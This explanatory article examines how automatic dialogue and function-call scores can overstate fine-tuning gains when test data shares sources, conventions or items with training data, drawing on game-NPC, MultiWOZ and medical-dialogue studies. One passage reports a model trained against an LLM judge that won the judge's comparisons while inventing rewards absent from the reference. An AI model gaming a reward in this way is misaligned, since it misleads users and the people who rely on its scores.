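# How automatic dialogue and function-call scores can overstate fine-tuning gains when test data resembles training data

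## Fine-tuning, automatic scores and what counts as a gain

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on examples of one task. Developers use it to turn a general model into a medical assistant, a booking agent or a game character, and they usually judge the result by an automatic score. A program compares the model's output with answers that the dataset's makers wrote, and the fine-tuned model scores higher than the original if its output is closer to those answers. But the test answers often come from the same people, tools and instructions as the training answers. The model can therefore learn the makers' habits of phrasing and labelling, which raises its score whether or not it has become more useful.

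### One turn in a weapon shop

A player in a fantasy game might ask a weapons shopkeeper what the Short Sword costs. The language model that writes the shopkeeper's lines hasn't been given the price, but it has a list of tools, including check_price, which takes a weapon's name and returns its price. The model first produces a function call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. Here, it calls check_price with the argument item_name set to "Short Sword". The game runs the tool and returns the price, and the model then writes the shopkeeper's reply.

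The question is made up, but the tool and the data format come from the Commonsense Persona-Grounded Dialogue Challenge, a 2025 competition for game characters organised by Sony. *Efficient Tool-Calling Multi-Expert NPC Agent for Commonsense Persona-Grounded Dialogue* (Nuriyev, 2025), a paper by one of the entrants, includes a sample record. The record starts with what applies to the whole conversation: the game world, the two characters, the stock of weapons and the weather. The turns follow, each with three entries that matter for scoring.

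| Entry for the turn | Content in the Short Sword case | Role in scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The player's question | Input to the model |
| Reference ("gold") call | check_price, item_name: "Short Sword" | The function-call score compares the model's call with it |
| Reference ("gold") reply | A line in which the merchant names the price | BLEURT compares the model's reply with it |

AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the competition, says in its *Final Evaluation Process* notice that the function-call score measures agreement in function names, argument names and argument values. BLEURT is a trained model that rates how well a text conveys the meaning of a reference text. The organisers averaged the two scores for conversations with tools.

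Neither comparison involves the player. In a failure Nuriyev describes, a player asks, "What can you tell me about this sword?" The tool returns a price of 300 gold, an attack value of 15 and a note that the sword is good for night battles, but the untuned model tells the player only the attack value. Its function call may match the reference perfectly even though the player never learns the price.

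### What the training changes

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the usual objective of fine-tuning as follows. The training set consists of pairs (x, y), where x is the input and y the desired output, and training adjusts the model's weights to maximise

Σ over all pairs (x, y) Σ over t of log P(y_t | x, y_<t).

Here y_t is the next token (a word or piece of a word) of the desired output, and y_<t is everything before it. In the weapon shop, x is the conversation with its background and y is the reference call or reply. Training thus makes each token of the makers' exact wording more probable. The formula does not distinguish tokens that help the player, such as the price, from tokens that reflect a writer's habits, such as greeting the player or preferring short sentences, so the model learns both.

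Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. Training a LoRA adapter takes fewer computing resources because developers train only a small set of added weights and keep the original model fixed. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the adapted layer uses W₀ + BA instead, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is small. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. With d and k both at 12,288, the width of GPT-3, and r at 4, W₀ holds about 151 million numbers, and A and B together hold about 98,000. Hu and colleagues report that LoRA reduces the number of weights to train by up to 10,000 times for GPT-3 as a whole. Subtracting BA restores the original model, which makes it easy to compare results before and after tuning.

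That comparison needs examples the model was not trained on, since a model can do well on its training examples by remembering them. Developers therefore divide a dataset into a training split, from which the model learns, and a test split, which they hold back for scoring. The test score estimates how the model would do on further items drawn in the same way. It is a much less reliable guide to items that arise in other ways, such as what real players type into a game.

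An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's output, often against a written rubric. It can give credit to a good reply that shares no wording with the reference, but it has its own biases. Huang, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI NPCs Powered by LLMs*, used a judge that gave a shopkeeper's or guild clerk's replies 0 to 5 points for qualities such as believability, consistency with the persona and flow of the dialogue. When they trained a model with the judge's score as the reward, the trained model beat the original in 85.4% of the judge's comparisons, while the competition's own score for this kind of dialogue fell from 0.61 to 0.60. In one case, a player asked what quests pay. In the reference reply, the guild pays gold and offers no special items, but the trained model described the clerk's twinkling eyes and suggested the player might earn unique weapons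 and magic items.

### Measured gain and its parts

The measured gain from fine-tuning is a subtraction:

measured gain = score(fine-tuned model) − score(original model), on the same test.

*Model Fusion with Multi-LoRA Inference for Tool-Enhanced Game Dialogue Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the games company NetEase, gives a real example. The team started from Qwen3-14B, an open model, and had 40 training conversations for the tool-using task. The original model scored 0.478 on that task and the model with LoRA adapters scored 0.536, a gain of 0.058. This difference measures the effect of training only if everything except the weights stays the same. Before any training, the team had already raised the score from 0.457 to 0.478 by showing the model the earlier turns of the conversation when it chose its function call. Measured from 0.457, the gain from training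 would have appeared to be 0.079.

Published tables often omit the fine-tuned model's score before tuning. *Deflanderization for Game Dialogue* (Buakhaw, Kerdthaisong and colleagues, 2025) compares a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, which scored 0.598, with untuned models, the best of which was Qwen3-8B at 0.518. The difference of 0.080 reflects both fine-tuning and the larger model size.

A measured gain is the difference between two models' scores on one test. It is overstated when someone takes it to show more improvement in real behaviour than there has been. Real behaviour here means what the system does for its users in unscripted conversations, including taking correct actions, making true statements and giving fitting replies. A function-call score seems easy to relate to real behaviour because it can be read as the share of requests handled correctly. A BLEURT point has no such natural reading,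 so readers of a results table have to decide for themselves how much improvement it represents.

A measured gain can come from better behaviour, convention match and recall of repeated items. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test holds 100 calls. The original model matches the reference on 50, and the tuned model matches it on those 50 and 12 more. Five of the new matches reflect better behaviour, because the original model had asked for the price of the wrong weapon. Four reflect convention match, because the original model's search would have found the same weapons but was worded differently from the reference. The tuned model has learned the dataset makers' wording, which makes no difference to players. The last three turns also appear in the training data, so the tuned model may only be repeating what it saw. A developer who announces that the shopkeeper now serves twelve more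 customers in every hundred has therefore overstated the gain. The test supports a claim of five, and perhaps a few more if the model would have got some of the repeated turns right without having seen them.

Real data contain many conventions that a model can learn to match. Minari, Ueno and Lee's *Iterative Prompt Engineering for NPC Dialogue Generation* reproduces a turn in which a player who has been using basic daggers wants something for a magic user in poor visibility. The reference call puts three descriptive phrases in one argument, separated by vertical bars. A plain phrase such as "dagger for a mage, good in the dark" might well return the same items. Reference replies follow conventions too. Buakhaw and colleagues found that they were direct and human-like, whereas an untuned model overacted its role.

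Matching such a habit can raise scores even without training. Minari and colleagues told their model to keep to three sentences, a limit they chose because most reference replies fit within it, and the scores on both of the competition's basic tasks rose by 0.007. The rise is tiny, and it is unclear how much of it comes from matching the references' convention. The team also argued that long replies bore players. If so, some of the change reflects better behaviour. A single edit can both match a convention and improve behaviour, so the three parts are easier to define than to measure. A model's total score can also rise while its accuracy falls, if it gains more from imitating the references than it loses through errors.

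The best evidence that a large part of a score gain can come from something other than better behaviour is from mathematics. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, collected reported results for fine-tuned versions of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored about 27 points higher than the original on average. They then briefly trained every model, including the original, on the test's kind of problem. They used reinforcement learning, first on one example with its answer and then on the test questions without their answers, treating the model's own most frequent answer as the target. After that the average gap almost disappeared, though models that had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions (the DeepSeek-R1-Distill versions) kept a lead. The original model had apparently been held back more by unfamiliarity with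 the task than by a lack of ability.

The practice is itself training, so it may have taught the original model some mathematics. Wang and Heckel found that accuracy was nearly the same on questions left out of the practice, which makes memorised questions an unlikely explanation but does not rule out that the model learned some mathematics. Familiarity can also be useful to a user whose problems come in the same form as the test's. The result applies to dialogue only by analogy, but the analogy is strong enough that nobody should assume by default that a gain is pure improvement.

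### Overlap and contamination

Convention match comes from distribution overlap, while recall comes from contamination. Distribution overlap means that the training and test data have similar sources, writers, topics, tools or conventions, even if no item occurs in both. Contamination means that the training data contains actual test items or near copies of them. For example, the shopkeeper model might train on conversations about bows and daggers, then be tested on a conversation by the same writers, with the same tools, in which a new customer asks about a Short Sword. This is distribution overlap. The training data would also be contaminated if it included the Short Sword conversation itself or a light paraphrase of it.

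Researchers generally treat only contamination as a fault. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) lists fine-tuning on a dataset's training split as "not contamination" and fine-tuning on its test split as "cheating". *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), a study of how to mix tasks for fine-tuning, likewise distinguishes related tasks from leaked test items, and describes an audit of about six million training and validation examples for such leakage. It also cites the rule used for Tulu 3, an open training recipe, of dropping any training dataset that overlaps with more than 2% of the evaluation suite. Because these checks look for matching items, a test can pass them all and still share all its conventions with the training data.

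### What rests on the score

Contamination at least has a recognised remedy, but developers have to check for contamination first. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that when fine-tuning data contain test material, training error falls and test accuracy rises, as they would if the model had improved. Developers can tell the difference only with a measurement from outside the usual set, such as a test written after the training data were complete. Without one, a company may misread the score and release a model because of it. The same is true of overlap, where there may be no repeated item to find.

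These scores can also determine rankings and prize money. In the 2025 competition, the organisers ranked the tool-using task on its automatic score alone, with no human evaluation, and AIcrowd lists a first prize of 1,000 dollars for that task in each of two tracks. The organisers used a different evaluation dataset in each round, which guards against repeated items but not against patterns that the datasets share.

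Research on game characters often lacks a baseline for comparison. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 papers, 12 of which used fine-tuning, mostly with LoRA adapters. Sixteen of the 42 had no baseline of any kind, and 33 listed the validity of evaluation as an open problem.

Where a baseline exists, the test data commonly comes from the same source as the training data. In *ProKG-Dial*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two language models, one asking and one answering, generate medical conversations from a database of medical facts. They split the 7,200 dialogues into 4,800 for training, 800 for development and 1,600 for testing, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with LoRA. On the test split, its BLEU-1 score, which counts single words shared with the reference, rose from 0.357 to 0.391. Its ROUGE-L score, which is based on the longest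 sequence of words shared with the reference in the same order, gaps allowed, rose from 0.344 to 0.384. The tuned model also scored higher than ChatGPT-4o, which got 0.375 on BLEU-1 and 0.353 on ROUGE-L.

The team had filtered out dialogues that were too similar to one another, so recall of repeated items probably explains little of this. Convention match may explain more. The generating models were instructed to write questions and answers of no more than 30 characters, and a model trained on 4,800 such dialogues will have learned to be brief. A model that answers a medical question in a full paragraph scores lower on both measures because of its length alone, even if its advice is sound.

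Liang and colleagues conclude that automatic and human evaluation both confirm an improvement in the dialogue system. However, their three experts rated 200 dialogues from the dataset, not replies from the tuned model. The ratings are high, between 4.26 and 4.87 out of 5, which is a reason to think the references are worth imitating. The experts did not assess whether the tuned model would give patients better answers than the original.

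## How test data comes to resemble training data

Most makers of dialogue datasets collect one set of conversations and then divide it, often at random, into training and test splits. Anything they did the same way throughout the collection appears in both splits. The same conversation can also end up in both through an accident of collection. The table lists six levels of overlap, roughly from strongest to weakest, with invented examples from the weapon shop. Identical dialogues and near copies are contamination, and the other levels are distribution overlap.

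| Level of overlap | Example from the weapon shop | What a model can learn that raises its score |
|---|---|---|
| Identical dialogues | The Short Sword conversation is in both splits | The exact reference call and reply |
| Near copies | The test version adds the speakers' names | Almost the whole reference call and reply |
| Shared goals and database entries | New conversations, but customers want the same things from the same stock | Which weapons and values are likely, without close attention to the request |
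| Shared function lists | Both splits use check_price and the same search tool | Which tool the makers usually expect and how they fill in its arguments |
| Shared writers and guidelines | The same few people write all the merchant's lines | The writers' habits of length, tone and labelling |
| Synthetic data from the same seeds | One language model writes both splits from one set of prompts | That model's stock phrases and typical turns of conversation |

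### Identical dialogues and near copies

The most detailed study of repeated dialogues predates today's models. Wen, Luo and Mou (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, examined DailyDialog, a set of everyday English conversations, and OpenSubtitles, a set of film subtitles. They compared two utterances u and v by their words, ignoring word order:

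R(u, v) = 2 × (words that u and v share) ÷ (words in u + words in v).

Each sample consists of a context and a reply. The team computed the ratio for both and kept the lower one, so that a common opening such as "hello" would not count as overlap unless the replies also matched. A test sample's overlap with the training set is its highest ratio with any training sample. By this measure, 23.15% of DailyDialog's test samples and 34.49% of OpenSubtitles' were identical to training samples.

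The repeats came from how the data was collected. DailyDialog's conversations came from English-learning websites, which probably use the same teaching material. OpenSubtitles groups subtitles by film, but a remake counts as a separate film even when it reuses much of the original's dialogue.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned T5-small, a small language model, and scored it with BLEU-2, which counts single words and pairs of words shared with the reference. On DailyDialog, the model scored about 34 on the original test set and about 8 after they removed test samples with an overlap above 0.80. On OpenSubtitles, the score fell from about 15 to 3. The model had learned particular replies from its training data. For example, it answered "Nice to see you, Patrick" with "Bob! I hear your team won the match", exactly as in the reference, although nothing in the greeting reveals that the speaker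 is called Bob.

The duplicates also distorted comparisons between models. On OpenSubtitles, the score was still rising after 1,000 passes through the training data, so a published result depended partly on when training stopped. Two earlier papers had reported BLEU-2 scores of 9.8 and 32.6 on this dataset. Wen and colleagues removed the duplicates, split the data again and retested several models. On single-turn DailyDialog, T5-small scored 8.74 and the older GPT-2 scored 7.67. AdaLabel and DialogBERT, whose makers had reported state-of-the-art results on the overlapping data, scored 6.72 and 5.42.

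The old split is still in use. *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting* (November 2026) reports that 134 of DailyDialog's 1,000 test dialogues also occur in its training split. Two of the three other datasets it checked had no repeated test dialogues, and the third had one. The check computes a hash, a short fingerprint of a text, for each complete dialogue and looks for identical hashes. This is quick and almost never produces a false match, but it misses copies that differ by even one character. It also misses exchanges repeated inside otherwise new dialogues, which may partly explain why the share is lower than the 23% that Wen and colleagues found for single exchanges.

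Word overlap catches many of these altered copies. In one DailyDialog pair, the test version differs from the training version only in its speaker labels, and the ratio is 0.80. But word overlap can mislead when a small change of wording matters. "What does the Short Sword cost?" has six words and "How much does the Short Sword cost?" has seven. They share five, so the ratio is 0.77. "What does the Long Sword cost?" has a ratio of 0.83 with the first question but needs a different function call. A developer who compared only the questions, using a threshold of 0.80, would keep the reworded duplicate and remove the new request.

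Developers of language models more often look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. *Tmax* (2026), on training agents to work in a computer terminal, describes the standard procedure. A training task counts as overlapping if any run of 13 tokens in it also occurs in a test task. Checking for shorter runs finds more copies but also more coincidental matches. In *SRPO* (2026), a check for eight-token runs flagged three of 500 mathematics problems, all because of stock phrases such as "find the value of x such that".

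This procedure works better on long task descriptions than on conversation. The question about the Short Sword has six words, so a 13-token window cannot fit inside it. If developers run the check on the complete record, including the game world and the stock list, it may flag almost every test item because the records share this background text.

Developers can use embeddings to find the training example closest in meaning to each test item. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2025), a paper on avoiding unnecessary tool calls, combines this method with a check on wording and concludes that overlap is negligible. No test query had a word-level similarity above 0.5 with any training query, and the embedding similarity between each test query and its closest training query averaged around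 0.40, where 1 is the maximum. The low average makes widespread copying unlikely, but a few test queries could still be close paraphrases of training queries.

High embedding similarity suggests that a training item duplicates a test item, but does not prove it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates", which are worded differently from a test item but teach a model how to solve it. Between 60% and 85% of the pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, so the team had a language model judge the candidates. On CodeForces, a programming benchmark, the judge still missed 30.4% of the pairs in which people had labelled one problem as containing the other. Standard checks did far worse, and none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates the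 team had confirmed.

Removing every copy of the test items from the training data would not remove all of the advantage. Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, into two halves of 125 items. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of one half, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Accuracy on the other half, which had no copies in the fine-tuning data, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a different set of mystery puzzles, stayed at about 28%. The two halves of MuSR are related in the same way as the training and test splits of a fine-tuning dataset, so the gain on the second half is due to distribution overlap.

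The lack of improvement on TrueDetective is weak evidence that the model learned nothing general, because it was close to guessing on that test from the start. The gain on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, did carry over to a related test, HumanEval, where accuracy rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. Training on the items nearest to MuSR by embedding, none of them duplicates, barely changed the score, so a similar topic alone is apparently not enough to raise it.

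### Shared goals and database entries

Two conversations can be worded differently and still require the same answer. Outside dialogue, *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) found that 30% of test questions had a duplicate in the training data, while 60% of test answers appeared there. A model could therefore have seen a test answer in training without seeing its question.

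The best-documented dialogue case is MultiWOZ, a set of about 10,000 conversations about hotels, restaurants and trains around Cambridge. One crowd worker played a tourist with an assigned goal, and another played the system and looked things up in a database. The data include a dialogue state for each turn, which records what the tourist has asked for as slots and values, such as "hotel area: north". These are much like the arguments of a function call.

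These annotations let researchers compare users' goals rather than their wording. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, found that the goals of 174 of the 1,000 test dialogues also appeared in the training or validation data. The test split contained no new slot-value pairs and only 12 new domain-slot-value combinations. This overlap is to be expected, because the dataset's makers split the dialogues at random and both the set of goals and the database were small. Nekvinda and Dušek conclude that the test hardly checks whether a system can generalise, since a system could in theory memorise the whole database and never consult it.

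*Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ* (Qian, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) measured how much models relied on names seen in training. The dataset has 13 destinations for train trips, but "cambridge" accounts for about half of the cases. In one dialogue, a model added Cambridge as the destination after the user had mentioned only a day. The researchers made a new test set by replacing names and other values with ones that did not occur in training. They scored models by joint goal accuracy, the share of turns in which every slot is exactly right. A fine-tuned BART model's score fell from 56.0% on the original test set to 27.0% on the new one. In a dialogue about the Hotel Kings Cross, the model recorded "a and b guest house", which neither speaker had mentioned.

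One wrong name makes a whole turn count as wrong, so the 29-point drop does not mean that the model got 29% more slots wrong. The replacement names came from another dataset, and some, such as "best western of long beach", sound odd in Cambridge, which may itself have made the task harder. But invented answers like the guest house are hard to explain except by memorisation. The model was small by current standards, but the risk remains with larger ones. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) warns that directly fine-tuning a large language model on MultiWOZ easily leads to memorisation.

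Comparing goals requires annotations, which many datasets lack. It also treats two goals as different if a single value differs, and it ignores wording. *FocusMem* (2026), on agents that use websites, addresses the single-value problem by comparing templates, which replace specific values with placeholders. Requests for a flight to Paris and a flight to Rome then count as the same task. In a weapon shop, however, all questions about prices would match, so a developer who removed every match might have little test data left.

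Dataset makers can also prevent some of this overlap when they split the data. *CMT-RAG* (2026) describes a dialogue dataset built from documents that keeps conversations relying on the same documents and linking facts in the same split. A later check found only three pairs of very similarly worded turns across splits, and the turns in each pair referred to different things and had different supporting evidence.

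Making a new train-test split does not remove what a model learned before fine-tuning. In *Generative Induction of Dialogue Task Schemas with Streaming Refinement and Simulated Interactions* (2025), one of the researchers asked several base models to recite the slots of MultiWOZ and another well-known dataset, and reports that models could do so from memory. This reduces the measured gain rather than inflating it, because a model that can already recall the slot names scores higher before fine-tuning and has less room to improve.

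### Shared function lists

Training and test data for tool use almost always share functions, partly because realistic sets of functions are expensive to assemble. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) names this cost as a reason function-calling benchmarks often cover a narrow range of functions, and proposes generating new ones automatically. When the functions are shared, a model can learn that most questions about weapons call for check_price, or that the dataset's makers leave an optional argument empty. Renaming the functions in the test would show how much the model relies on their names.

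The most thorough recent audit comes from Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs*. They built a test of 145 tasks that require several calls to Korean government data services, and a training set of 1,781 tasks on many of the same services. Their audit compared the two sets in several ways:

| What they compared | Overlap with the training data |
|---|---|
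| Exact wording of the test queries | 0 of 145 |
| Functions in the reference calls | 135 of 217 (62.2%) |
| Links in which one function's output supplies another's input | 0 of 178 |
| Any two consecutive calls | 4.4% |

A developer who compared only the wording of the training and test data could find no overlap even when the two sets share many functions. Links between functions also matter, because a model could memorise a chain of calls during training and reuse it on the test. Comparing wording, functions and links would still miss shared patterns in argument values, such as a preferred date format, and functions that do the same thing under different names.

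Kim and colleagues also tested whether the gain depended on the shared functions. Thirty-one test tasks use services that never occur in the training data, apart from a general calculator function. With four attempts per task, their small model solved 9 of these before fine-tuning and 16 after, a rise of 22.6 percentage points, compared with 15.9 points over the full test. Seven extra tasks are too few to show that the gain is larger on unfamiliar services, but the result counts against the idea that the model had merely memorised familiar ones.

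Two features of the design may explain why so much of the gain carried over. Experts wrote the test tasks and language models wrote the training queries, so the two sets did not share their writers' habits. The training also rewarded correct answers and correct final system states, and gave no credit for imitating a reference call. Many fine-tuning projects have neither safeguard. Kim and colleagues list two public training sets, APIGen-MT and Nemotron, built in the environments of τ-bench and τ²-bench, which are popular tests of customer-service agents. A model trained on such data and then scored on the matching benchmark has already used that benchmark's tools in training.

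### Shared writers, guidelines and generators

Dataset makers often hire a small number of writers, whose habits then appear in both the training and test data. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied this in three datasets of questions and sentence pairs. The researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise the most productive writers from their text alone. It reached an F1 score of 0.8 (1 is perfect) for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

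Geva and colleagues then divided the data so that no writer contributed to both training and test. In OpenBookQA, accuracy on each of five groups of unseen writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. In the other two datasets, MNLI and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, it fell for about half of the groups. To check whether some writers simply set harder questions, the team moved a small part of a writer's questions into the training data. For the five main writers in OpenBookQA and in CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the remaining questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, so the questions had been hard mainly because the model had not trained on others by the same writers. MNLI showed little change, perhaps because it was much larger and had 380 writers.

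Labelling habits can matter as much as style. In MultiWOZ, Qian and colleagues found two similar conversations in which the system suggests All Saints Church and the user asks for more details. Only one of the two workers labelling them added the church's name to the dialogue state. After the team made such labels consistent, the fine-tuned BART model's joint goal accuracy rose from 56.0% to 67.4%. Part of the rise came from answers that had been scored as wrong under the old labels. A score on this kind of data therefore depends partly on how well the model predicts what a labeller would have written.

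Checking whether training and test data share writers requires a record of who wrote each example, which published datasets often omit. Even when different people wrote the two sets, both may follow the same conventions if the writers were given the same guidelines. For example, the guidelines for ProKG-Dial's medical dialogues limit each reply to 30 characters, so new writers following them would also write short replies.

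A language model generates synthetic data from prompts, much as human writers work from guidelines. *Improving Generalization in Intent Detection* (2025) uses a dataset of user requests generated entirely by language models, with 9,500 for training and 500 for testing. The dataset's makers knew the limits of such a test and added three more sets with types of request that do not occur in training. Searching for copies helps little with synthetic data, because a model can generate endless new sentences from the same seeds. Comparing the prompts and source material, or having a different model generate a second test set, is more informative.

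The evidence on how much a shared generator matters is mixed. *Silencer* (2025) extends the concept of self-bias, a model's undue advantage on its own output, to benchmarks that a model has generated. Some of the models it tested nevertheless did relatively worse on generated benchmarks than on human-written ones, which the paper attributes to the human-written benchmarks having contaminated the models' training data. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) compares a test of role conflicts written by GPT-4.1 with a second version written by another model. GPT-4.1 had no advantage on its own version, and the ranking of models stayed much the same. Neither study fine-tuned a model on the generator's output, which would probably match the model to the test more closely than being the generator does.

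### Whether users resemble the test data

A developer could argue that overlap is not a defect, since test data should resemble training data if both resemble what users will ask. For example, a shopkeeper in a finished game will always have the same tools and nearly the same stock, so a model that has learned them well will play the role better. Spiesberger and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own study, that developers may not need models that generalise widely if training can cover every common task. They call the objection valid, but answer that developers should then say openly that they are departing from the usual separation of training and test data. They add that broad coverage may still not do everything that real generalisation does.

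There is evidence for the objection that repetition in test data reflects real use. Qian and colleagues left the bias towards certain names in their training data because it partly reflects the real world. Real requests can be even more repetitive than test data. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares synthetic questions about a set of documents with questions from real users, who mostly wanted class schedules, exam deadlines and forms. A system that always returned the five most requested pages scored 0.545 on the real questions and 0.233 on the synthetic ones. Learning what people usually request is useful while those requests stay common, but the drop that Qian and colleagues measured with unfamiliar names matters when, for example, a game adds new weapons.

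But the objection applies only to the requests in a test, not to the reference answers. If the requests resemble those of real users, the test is a fair sample of the work to be done. Users never see the reference answers, so matching them more closely does not in itself help users. Suppose the writers always have the merchant end a reply with "traveller". A tuned model that does the same will match the reference more closely, but the player learns the same price. Some players may enjoy the touch, which would make it a real improvement, but the score alone cannot show this. The label for All Saints Church is a clearer case, because it depends on which labeller was working. Predicting that would not help future tourists, even if they all asked exactly what the MultiWOZ tourists asked.

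Scripted requests may not resemble real ones either. In MultiWOZ, crowd workers played tourists and worked from a list of things to ask for. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, the real questions were short, often a single phrase, and nearly half needed live information or a refusal. The synthetic questions were detailed, and the documents always contained an answer.

In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied logs of real users and found that they combine several requests in one message, leave out information they have already given, and switch between tasks, questions and small talk. The team built a test of 1,024 tasks around these habits. The tool-specialised model xLAM-2-70B correctly completed 64.5% of the tasks that needed a single call, the highest figure among the 16 leading models in the main comparison. On tasks where the model should first have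 asked the user for details, it scored 28.9%, compared with 52.3% for Gemini-2.0-Thinking, a general model. This pattern would fit training data in which users nearly always state everything a call needs. However, the comparison does not measure a gain from fine-tuning, because it leaves out the model xLAM was fine-tuned from, and newer models may do better on both kinds of task. The test is also partly artificial, since language models wrote its conversations from samples of the logs, and every conversation contains the difficult habits, which are presumably less frequent in real use.

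Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in the 165 customer-service tasks of τ-bench, a role normally played by a language model. They compared these conversations with those of 31 simulated users talking to the same agent. The simulated users were more cooperative and more alike, gave their information at the start, and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

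The people in this study were also playing assigned roles, so customers with their own money at stake may differ even more from simulated ones. If a developer uses a simulated customer to generate both training and test conversations, neither set will contain much impatience or vagueness. The tuned model's score then measures how well it serves customers who explain themselves fully and rarely complain.

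## How BLEURT scores a reply, and what fine-tuning changes in the score

A model fine-tuned on data that overlaps with the test set learns how the reference writers phrase things. How much this raises its score depends on the metric. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words, so a good paraphrase can score low. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) instead uses a language model trained to predict how a person would rate the text, so its scores depend less on exact wording than BLEU's. But BLEURT still measures how close a reply is to a reference, and fine-tuning on reference replies brings a model's output closer to the references.

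### From two texts to one number

BLEURT's input consists of two texts: the reference x and the candidate x̃, which in the weapon shop is the model's reply. An existing language model, BERT, processes both together and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. It also produces one for a marker at the start of the input, and Sellam and colleagues treat that vector, v, as a summary of the pair. A linear layer then turns it into a predicted rating:

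ŷ = Wv + b.

The layer multiplies each number in v by a learned weight from W, adds up the results and adds a learned constant b. In the larger of the two original versions, v has 1,024 numbers. To train the metric, the team used N pairs of texts to which people had given a rating y. They adjusted BERT's weights together with W and b to minimise the average squared error:

loss = (1/N) Σ (y_i − ŷ_i)².

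BLEURT scores a reply only by comparing it with the reference. It doesn't use the player's question, the shopkeeper's persona or the price that the tool returned, so a reply can match the reference well even if it fits the conversation badly. A false price in the reply can lower the score only if the reference contains the true one.

### Training on altered sentences, then on human ratings

Human ratings were scarce, with only 5,360 in the smallest training set. A metric trained on so few examples could easily fail on texts unlike them. Sellam and colleagues therefore first trained BERT on pairs of original and altered sentences, which they made from 1.8 million segments of Wikipedia text. They blanked out words and had BERT fill the gaps, which changes the content but keeps the sentence fluent. They also translated sentences into another language and back, which gives paraphrases with occasional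 mistakes. They then deleted random words from some of the altered sentences to imitate broken output. This produced about 6.5 million altered sentences.

The model trained on these pairs without human ratings, by learning to predict nine signals that a computer can calculate. Three were existing metrics: BLEU, ROUGE and BERTscore, which compares vectors for the words instead of the words themselves. Four came from translation models and estimated how likely one sentence was to result from translating the other into French or German and back. The eighth came from a classifier that predicted whether the original sentence implied the altered one, contradicted it or did neither. The ninth recorded whether the alteration came from translation or from gap-filling. When the team tested the signals separately, BLEU and ROUGE made BLEURT slightly worse, while BERTscore, the translation scores and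 the classifier's output improved it.

The last step in training BLEURT was fine-tuning on human ratings from WMT, an annual machine translation event where raters judge how well a translation expresses the meaning of a reference. Sellam and colleagues measured each metric's agreement with the raters by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the metric and the raters order every pair of translations alike and −1 if they always disagree. On the 2017 data, the average tau was 0.625 for BLEURT, 0.580 for the best version of BERTscore and 0.324 for BLEU.

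Text generators improve over the years, so a metric trained on ratings of old systems has to score better ones. The BLEURT team simulated this by keeping mostly low-rated translations for training and mostly high-rated ones for testing. A higher skew factor widened the gap in ratings between the two groups. At the highest setting, 3.0, only 11.9% of the 5,344 training records remained. Without pre-training on artificial sentence pairs, BLEURT performed worse than BERTscore at a skew of 1.0 and worse than BLEU from 1.5. With that pre-training, it performed worse than the other metrics only at 3.0.

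However, every metric agreed less with the raters as the test translations got better. The usual explanation is that telling good translations from bad ones is easier than ranking several good ones. A developer comparing a competent model with its fine-tuned version has the harder task of ranking good outputs.

Most current results use a later version of BLEURT. Google Research has recommended BLEURT-20 since October 2021 and cites *Learning Compact Metrics for MT* (2021) as the work behind it. *BLEURT Checkpoints* reports that BLEURT-20 uses a larger multilingual model and was trained on about 430,000 rated pairs and 160,000 artificial ones. In some artificial pairs the candidate is random tokens, and in others it is an exact copy of the reference, which the developers treated as a perfect output. BLEURT-20 is therefore designed to score a reply at the top of the scale when it repeats the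 reference word for word.

BLEURT-20's scores mostly lie between 0 and 1. Different versions give different scores, so a before-and-after comparison has to use the same one. The smallest version has 30 million weights, compared with BLEURT-20's 579 million, and its agreement with raters on translations out of English is 0.385, compared with 0.520. Google Research cautions that single scores are noisy and recommends averaging over many sentences. It also says the metric does not cleanly separate meaning from fluency, partly because the raters' judgements of meaning tended to rise with fluency. A rise in BLEURT may therefore reflect smoother English as well as more accurate content.

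### One reference for many good replies

A source sentence largely determines what a good translation must express, whereas many replies may suit the same moment in a conversation. Test data usually contain one or a few of those replies. Wakaki, Mitsufuji and colleagues (2024) call this the one-to-many issue in *ComperDial*.

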